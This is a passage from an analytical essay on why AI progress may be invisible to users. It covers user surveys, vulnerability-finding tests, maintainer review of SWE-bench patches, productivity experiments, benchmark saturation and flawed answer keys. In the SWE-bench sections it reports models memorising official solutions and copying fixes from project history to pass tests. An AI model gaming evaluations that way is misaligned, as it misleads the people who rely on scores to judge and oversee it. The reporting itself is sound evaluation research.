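The Rasch example helps explain how personality could matter more than ability. On easy tasks, upgrading from the middle model to the strongest would change fewer than one result in a hundred, but a colder tone would affect every reply. A user whose tasks the middle model already handles might therefore see such an upgrade as a clear loss. So might someone with hard tasks who valued companionship more than accuracy.

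The backlash is poor evidence about GPT-5's ability because the loudest critics weren't a random sample and had several different grievances. Any user whose questions went to a weaker model had a complaint about quality unrelated to whether their tasks were too easy to show progress. A slight majority also preferred GPT-5 in the blind votes, so the dislike was not universal.

### Surveys of light and heavy users

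The best way to measure perceived progress would be to ask light and heavy users the same questions after each major release, but the available surveys mostly cover heavy users.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI tools increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. Those who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. When asked about speed, the median respondent reported a threefold increase. METR expected a larger figure for speed because people may use AI to quickly do many extra tasks of little value.

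The pattern fits the idea that people with demanding work see more progress, but enthusiasts may also use AI more and overestimate what it does for them. Respondents gave their estimates for all three years in the same survey, so anyone who already believed that AI was improving quickly could have given rising estimates for that reason alone. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew of its earlier finding that programmers overestimated AI's benefits, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. It could examine the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

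Anthropic's June edition includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records. People who more often delegated whole tasks said that AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by watching it succeed, or they may have delegated more because they already believed it. People with at least 15 years' work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year, and were especially likely to say that AI lacks judgement and personal relationships. This may be because experienced people do harder work or because they are better at seeing what is wrong with an answer.

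Expectations for the coming year varied much less. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within 12 months, and the expected increase was about the same across occupations and levels of experience. But a person can expect rapid progress without having noticed any. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period studied, which would remove many of the occasional users who say nothing has changed.

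## Whether benchmark gains appear in the results of work

Surveys record what people believe AI does for them. A more direct test is whether newer models change the results of work, such as the number of software flaws a team finds, the share of code a project accepts or the time a report takes. If benchmark scores rise and these results don't improve, that supports the rival explanation that benchmark gains don't carry over to work. The evidence is stronger when the work is hard and someone qualified can check it.

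### A security start-up that saw little improvement

In spring 2025 a founder of the security start-up ZeroPath, who posts as lc, published *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. ZeroPath uses AI models to search code for security flaws. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had brought an obvious improvement. The company then tried nearly every major release advertised as better. Two later versions of Sonnet helped a little, but the other new models, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made no significant difference to the company's internal benchmark results or its developers' ability to find new bugs. Founders of AI companies in other industries told lc much the same.

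A task ceiling can't explain this, because the models were failing. According to lc, they levelled off below a professional's performance and made mistakes a professional wouldn't. A judge ceiling is also unlikely, since specialists checked the output and can often test whether a flaw is real.

One commenter suspected that later models had little room to improve on the internal benchmark, because lc had mentioned that 3.5 Sonnet was already beginning to saturate it. That limit wouldn't explain why the developers didn't find more bugs in real software, where plenty remained.

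Another commenter pointed to a test by the search company Kagi, which says its questions aren't online. GPT-4.5 scored 69% on it, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, up from 44% for 3.5 Sonnet. Memorising test answers shouldn't have raised these scores, so the models had evidently improved at short, self-contained questions. But finding a vulnerability requires working through a large codebase and understanding what its owners need to protect. A commenter who works at Google DeepMind said that the company tries hard to keep test data out of training but does optimise for well-known benchmarks, which the commenter thought had mostly stopped predicting usefulness.

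lc also suspected that the models were trying to sound clever. ZeroPath told them to report only flaws that affected a live service, but they kept listing harmless "potential" problems. A model could understand code better and still leave an overworked security team with just as many useless warnings.

The harness may also have been at fault. An engineer doing the same kind of work had seen no benefit from OpenAI's reasoning models either, but didn't know whether the models lacked the ability or needed different prompts. Another commenter noted that METR had found these models worked best with a substantially different harness. A company may therefore underestimate a new model if it puts the model into a system tuned for an old one.

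### What later models found

When a reader asked whether things had changed since Claude Opus 4.5, someone, apparently lc, replied "Completely different" and described the vulnerabilities that the newest Codex models were finding as "crazy".

A test by the same company supports a more cautious assessment. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) used 435 C functions (short sections of a program) with known vulnerabilities, each paired with its repaired version. A model got a pair right if it reported a flaw in the vulnerable version and none in the repaired one.

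| Model and instructions | Pairs right | Known flaws found | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in an earlier study | 12.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Opus 4.6, no justification required | 13.6% | 27.1% | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.6, detailed justification | 20.1% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| Opus 4.6, detailed justification and a second agent to check it | 23.2% | 28.5% | 43.2% |

With the simplest instructions, Opus barely beat GPT-4, a model about three years older. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no while Opus had to list specific flaws. Still, someone who tried only the simplest instructions could have concluded that progress had stopped, even though better instructions would have raised Opus's score by almost ten points.

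All of these scores are below the 25% of pairs that random labelling would get right, because a model tends to give the same verdict on two nearly identical versions of a function. This makes random labelling too harsh a comparison. The figures in the last row imply that when Opus did give different verdicts, it picked the vulnerable version about 72% of the time, so it had a real but unreliable ability to recognise the flaws. The flaws were public, so Opus may have seen some of them in training.

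The results varied between runs. With the second agent, Opus got 175 pairs right in at least one of three attempts but only 49 in all three. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) describes a similar pattern on a test of general reasoning and web search, where accuracy had risen much faster than consistency. Users who can't predict which attempts will succeed still have to check them all, so higher average accuracy saves them less work than they might expect.

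Other evidence from 2026 suggests that models have become much better at finding software vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a search for dangerous bugs in zlib, a heavily reviewed compression library. Earlier models tended to read the code and flag suspicious parts, but GPT-5.5-Cyber rated that approach as inefficient and built tools to run the library on large numbers of test inputs. The security firm was withholding its findings until the developers had fixed the bugs, so outsiders couldn't yet check them. The researcher Nicholas Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that models could already find bugs for people who tried hard, but that recently "you don't really have to try very hard".

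Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, according to figures that Schneier (2026) reproduces. AI may have found many of them, but the totals alone don't show who found them or how much harder people were looking.

Despite these gains, lc may have been right in 2025. A commenter suggested then that AI companies were investing less in security than in programming, and that recent progress came from training in particular fields. In February 2026, the former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek argued, in remarks that Willison reproduced, that finding vulnerabilities suits language models well and that AI companies had the money and motivation to make models better at it. If security work improved because developers later trained models for it, higher programming scores had not carried over to security in early 2025.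 Better general ability and better harnesses could also explain the improvement.

Even specialists can choose a test too hard to show progress. In *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), ZeroPath asked models to take control of some of the internet's most important software by finding and exploiting an unknown flaw. Every model tested in July scored zero.

### Code that passes tests but not review

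In programming, researchers can compare a benchmark score with professional judgement of the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, known as a pull request or patch, which succeeds if it passes automated tests. In the actual projects, maintainers also decide whether a change is good enough to merge into the main code.

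In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, without being told who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent or changing standards. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

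Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than their test score. METR also estimated each model's time horizon at 50% success under both standards.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, of about 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
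|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The gap between the last two columns is dependable, but the month-by-month and model-by-model changes are not, because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4 points (standard error 12) when METR excluded GPT-5. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

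*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, used the same figures to draw a stronger conclusion, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the acceptance rates by fitting each to all but one of the models and predicting the rate of the one left out. A constant rate predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single jump followed by a plateau and 0.0129 for steady growth.

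Five models are too few to show that no improvement took place. With about 95 tasks per model, chance alone would typically move an acceptance rate near one third by about 5 percentage points, or 7 after METR's adjustment. With that much noise, a flat line can easily outperform a sloping one even if the models are improving. The result shows only that the data contain no clear evidence of improvement. According to the blog, nobody had reviewed later models' patches as carefully.

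The reasons for rejection suggest some progress that acceptance rates don't show. Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches worked and were turned down only for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. A maintainer might need only minutes to tidy up such a patch. METR gave the models a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable code.

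In a smaller 2025 study, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and judged none of it ready to merge. But those tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. Harder tests that incorporate maintainers' standards now exist. On the hardest part of one, FrontierCode, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% in June 2026 (Hyrax, 2026). Models still have plenty of room to improve on it, but one score doesn't show how quickly they are improving.

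Maintainers can make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) found that projects accepted 41% of AI agents' attempts to make software run faster and 80% of people's. Of the 30 merged changes the researchers measured, only 18 delivered the intended improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 sets of tests that came with merged changes, 17 also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

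*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that would need a fix looked almost the same as the others. This is a judge ceiling among professionals, because reviewers could enforce standards of style and design but couldn't reliably tell which changes would fail. They would therefore hardly notice during review if a model made fewer such mistakes.

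### Workers with weaker and stronger models

Experiments can measure how models affect workers by giving different models to similar workers. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 models or with no AI. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones.

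Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for a second study with the same title. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a company's expansion and analysing an experiment. Each year of model progress reduced the time taken on tasks by about 8%.

An 8% time saving is about two minutes on a 25-minute task, which few people would notice. If a worker's times typically vary by 40% from one task to the next, then by the same reasoning as for blind votes, they would need to time about 490 tasks with each model to detect this difference reliably. A large employer could time that many tasks, but an individual would probably report no change.

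The true gain from newer models may be smaller than 8%, because Merali treated workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore come from the difference between having AI and having none. Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%, so an upgrade would be much harder to notice than someone's first use of AI. On tasks that required working with other software, the yearly time saving was only 4.8%, which could be due to chance. The participants had plain chatbots without the tools that later agents use, so the result may not hold for current products.

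The quality of the work supports both explanations more strongly. On the written and analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone, on a scale from 0 to 7. Those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. People scored 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. People using AI therefore improved the weakest models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

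Merali suggests that people aimed for work that was good enough. That is puzzling, because a grade of at least 5 doubled their pay and the average grade was below 5. Someone who submitted the best model's answer unedited would probably have earned the bonus. Perhaps people couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own version, which would be a judge ceiling. They may also have used the model for only part of the task, or written worse prompts than the researchers did.

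If the participants failed to recognise good work, the judge ceiling both hid the model's improvement from them and kept it out of the final product. An employer who looked only at that product would correctly conclude that a better model had not raised its quality, even though the model's own work had improved. Translators' grades did rise with better models, possibly because a translator can compare each sentence with the original.

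### Felt speed and bottlenecks

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. A follow-up in 2026 suggested a speed-up, though METR considered the result unreliable, partly because developers were avoiding tasks that they might have to do without AI.

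In 2025, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their working time by 39% of the time a task would have taken without it, nearly five times the yearly saving in Merali's second experiment. Such impressions are too inaccurate to show whether a year of progress has made work faster. This applies equally to people who feel that a new model has transformed their work and people who feel no change.

Real gains can also get lost between one person's task and the finished product. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Software needs more than code. Someone has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them together and approve the release. If coding takes up a share $c$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

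$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + \frac{c}{k}}$$

A 180% rise means $k$ is 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work, output would rise by 30%, as in the study. If the next model doubled coding speed from there, releases would rise by only another 9%, and even instant coding could not raise them more than 56% above the original level. People who judge progress by finished products would see it slow while the models were still improving quickly at coding.

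This calculation assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. If much of it is unnecessary, or only repairs earlier mistakes, activity will also grow faster than releases. A company should be able to tell this problem from a review bottleneck, where good changes pile up and adding reviewers increases the number of releases. When the code is poor, reviewers reject more of it or the company spends more time on fixes.

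Epoch AI tried to measure finished code more directly. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models had stopped helping programmers. However, the estimates come from AI models, and OpenAI's programmers are unusually well placed to use its products. The time needed to reproduce a change is also a poor measure of its value.

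### Which explanation fits each result

| Result | Improvement that people can't see | Benchmark gains that don't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath found no more bugs in early 2025 | Poor fit, because specialists were checking hard tasks | Good fit, though the harness may have held the models back |
| Maintainers rejected half the patches that passed tests | Fits the shift towards less serious faults | Good fit for the size of the gap, but the trend is unclear |
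| Workers' times fell by about 8% a year | Good fit, because few individuals could detect it | Poor fit, except on tasks that needed other software |
| Better models didn't raise the quality of assisted work | Fits if workers couldn't recognise better answers | Fits, because the final work didn't improve |
| Coding activity grew much faster than releases | Fits if review or planning was the bottleneck | Fits if much of the extra code had little value |

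The best evidence for the rival explanation, that test scores exaggerated progress on difficult work, comes from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. That explanation was reasonable for that period, and ZeroPath's experience is hard to explain any other way unless its harness was at fault. The company's later experience gives reason to doubt that the gap between scores and results lasted. Kirgis likewise thinks it was reasonable to believe in the summer of 2025 that progress had stalled, but no longer reasonable by March 2026.

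Maintainers have not yet reviewed code from 2026 models blind, as they did for earlier models in METR's study. A useful repeat would include models from both years, use new problems that neither could have seen in training, and let each model revise its work after feedback. It should also record how much time maintainers spent on corrections and how often the merged code later failed, since a model can save work by reducing either one without raising its acceptance rate.

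## How benchmarks reach their ceilings and what they stop showing

A benchmark can make models look better than they are, as SWE-bench Verified did by passing patches that maintainers would have rejected. It can also reach a test ceiling and make a better model look no better than its predecessor. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated that 29 of 60 language benchmarks could barely separate the best models.

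### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but low, the benchmark has only stagnated. For example, five models that all score 99% on a mathematics test have little room left to improve, but if they all score 30%, a new training method might still raise one model's score. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models that all beat people can still differ from one another.

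To put a number on this, the paper takes the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, $s_1$ and $s_5$, and divides the gap between them by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The saturation index is then

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

It is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the noise and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The effective number of questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the square root of the actual number.

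MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how this works. OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2%, and the fifth model had 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.992 \times 0.008 + 0.982 \times 0.018}{22.4}} \approx 0.034$$

The gap of 0.010 is about 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 29 benchmarks in the top two groups, 14 had an index of 0.9 or above.

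### How much the settings matter

Taking the square root treats MATH-500 as if it had 22 questions, and a benchmark with 2,500 questions as if it had 50. The table shows the paper's five worked examples recalculated with the real number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Index with the square root | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
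| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

Counting all of MATH-500's questions moves it from very high saturation to low. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated. But the purpose of a large test is to make the standard error small. Some reduction is defensible, since questions in a benchmark often resemble one another and the scores come from leaderboards with different test conditions, but these reasons don't explain why it should be a square root.

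Using every question wouldn't fix the index either. If five equally good models took a test and their errors were independent, luck alone would typically leave the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart. The index would then be about 0.07, which the paper classes as low saturation, even though the models didn't differ in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top models are only 1.2 standard errors apart under the square-root rule. That is below the paper's own threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, yet the paper says the benchmark discriminates strongly.

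The paper tested how much these choices affect its results. Only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same group, out of five, when all the questions were counted, and 48.3% did when the first model was compared with the third instead of the fifth. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. So it is fairly safe to say that MATH-500 separates top models less well than TruthfulQA does, but the "nearly half" figure would change under another reasonable formula.

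The index also leaves out the second condition in the definition. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the leading model always reaches it. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have many tasks that no model can do.

### Which benchmarks last longer

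Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that could be due to chance. The effect of question count is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap in scores. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

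Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Several features that people expect to help, such as open-ended answers instead of multiple choice and varied wording instead of templates, made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts didn't matter once the paper adjusted for the benchmarks' age.

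Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how long benchmarks with private and public questions last, and they conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. If models reached the ceiling mainly by memorising published questions, the private benchmarks should last longer, so this is some evidence against contamination as the main cause. The evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, still had the highest index of the worked examples.

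### When a perfect answer gets the wrong mark

A benchmark's real ceiling can be well below 100%, because a perfect model loses marks when the answer key is wrong or an automatic test rejects a correct program. If the grading rejects every correct answer on a share $e$ of the tasks, a model that scores $s$ without cheating can improve by at most $1 - e - s$, not the $1 - s$ implied by the leaderboard.

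SWE-bench Verified had such a false ceiling. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

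The most common kind of flawed test required a detail that was left out of the problem description. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its test tried to import a function named `get_annotation`. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for features outside the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but it came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three.

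About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed, which puts the highest score a model could fairly reach near 84%. The best model therefore had about three points of headroom rather than the apparent 19. This ceiling is approximate, since a model might happen to choose the name that a test requires. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), a preprint comparing models' scores in programming and science, reports a pattern that the ceiling could also explain. The five best programming models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on the GPQA science questions. They may have been equally good at programming, but a test with three points of headroom would have made them look equal even if they were not.

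A model that has memorised official solutions can score above a false ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added that parameter in a later version. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over six months. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some solutions or problem descriptions, and Gemini did so when given only the task number.

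This is the best evidence so far for the rival explanation, that models have memorised answers. That is especially likely near a false ceiling, where there are few other ways to score higher. Memorising a few points' worth of answers wouldn't explain the earlier gains, such as the rise from 30 to 60 passed patches out of about 95 in METR's study. But it could explain a rise from 78% to 81%, which is therefore weak evidence of progress.

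### The replacement had the same fault

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

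An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed every suspicious task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

Models had already scored 80.3%, though the ceiling should be 70% if 30% of the tasks are broken. This is partly because some tests are too lenient, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Leaving out those tasks raises their estimate of the ceiling to about 75%, still below the models' score. Models must therefore have passed some tests that a sound solution would normally fail, by guessing, remembering, or finding the expected details. The Decoder's *OpenAI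 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes.

OpenAI has an interest here, since it sells models that these benchmarks rank. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit, broadly supports OpenAI's claim but gives a lower estimate of the share of unsolvable tasks, 15% to 24%. The highest possible score without cheating would then be between 76% and 85%. On that estimate, a score of 80.3% might involve no cheating, and it would leave almost no room for improvement.

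Overly strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, but a single percentage shows neither effect. OpenAI's first audit could hardly have found lenient tests, because it examined only tasks that a model often failed. Lenient tests were probably at least as serious a problem as strict ones, given that maintainers in METR's review rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

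Even expert mathematicians write faulty questions, although mathematics should be easier to mark than programming. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that take a specialist hours or days, and a program checks the final answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole collection. The corrected version, released on June 12, dealt with errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

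If correct answers to all 19 of those problems would have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the highest possible score may have been higher. Either way, a model stuck at 60% on the old version could have been mediocre or excellent at mathematics.

AI models helped to find these errors, as they did in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A model might call a question faulty because it got the question wrong, but Epoch had people review the flags before it changed anything. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers found more broken tasks than the AI agents did, which suggests that the agents weren't too quick to call tasks broken.

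Even with the errors removed, Tier 4 was saturated within 14 months of its launch. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. GPQA lasted longer. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on its hardest questions in November 2023, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) didn't call the benchmark clearly saturated until May 2026.

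Since two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, 97.6% probably means 40 of the 41 private ones. If a successor were as far above Astra as each model in the Rasch example was above the last, and the problems were all equally hard, it would solve about 0.9 more of them on average. A difference of one problem could easily be luck, so Tier 4 could no longer detect even a very large improvement.

One reason for caution about Astra's score of 97.6% on FrontierMath is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained on them, but separate scores for the problems it could and couldn't see would settle whether it did. The problems also have a single checkable answer, so the score is little evidence of whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or write a readable proof.

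### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 either stopped being a challenge even faster or is still one, depending on which score one uses. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests on which people do well and AI does badly, released this collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Models lose points for using more moves than a typical person who finished the level, so trying every possibility doesn't earn full marks.

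In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* gave official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, mainly from what it lets the model remember. A game can take hundreds of moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. A model could work out on move 40 that a blue tile opens a door, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again on move 41. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, it also found that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

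The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. Neither harness gives the model the rules.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
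|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |

Memory affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, even with no separate reasoning. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), presumably because Astra didn't have to work out each game afresh on every move. They also finished about 3.7 times faster.

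ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies because every model plays under the same conditions. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. Sol would also have scored higher with a better memory. On the public games, keeping its reasoning and condensing the record raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

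The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra can do with the kind of memory it has in real products. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to people who use those products, even though it's the wrong one for ranking companies.

How much headroom ARC-AGI-3 has left therefore depends on the harness, with 37 points on the Standard harness and almost none on the adapter. Other models may be at the ceiling too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up, two models that are 32 points apart under identical conditions score almost the same when each has a harness that suits it.

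A score near 100% also doesn't show how efficiently Astra played. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who finished it, in tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to distinguish people from AI for longer. Counting moves could still show progress after the percentage stops rising, but only until models approach the fewest moves needed to finish a level.

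ARC Prize points out that none of this makes Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real work has neither.

### Room that a saturated benchmark doesn't show

Epoch's May post attributes the speed of these changes to the kind of tasks the benchmarks used. Most well-known reasoning benchmarks consisted of text-only questions that experts could solve in a few hours and whose answers were easy to mark. Models improved fastest on that kind of task. Dropping any one of these restrictions exposed weaknesses again, so the fast progress does not show that models have mastered everything people can test.

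Epoch's staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models which step of the printed instructions first used each piece. The best models got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that a person could do the whole task in well under half an hour. Spatial tasks like this need no special knowledge, and anyone can check the answers, so a person who brings one to a chatbot is at neither a task ceiling nor a judge ceiling. They would see the models' mistakes, and would notice progress as the models improved.

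Models also still fail some easy text questions. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch's author thinks such mistakes are getting rarer and matter little in practice, since models may catch them during longer tasks. But a model can average 98% on a hundred questions while failing the same two every time, and someone who asks those two will reasonably doubt the score.

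### What saturation costs in safety decisions

Companies also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They usually argue that if a model fails a test that is easier than the dangerous task, it can't do the task itself, so a low score supports release. If the model gets a perfect score, they can no longer make that argument. But the score doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task, which may still be much harder than the test.

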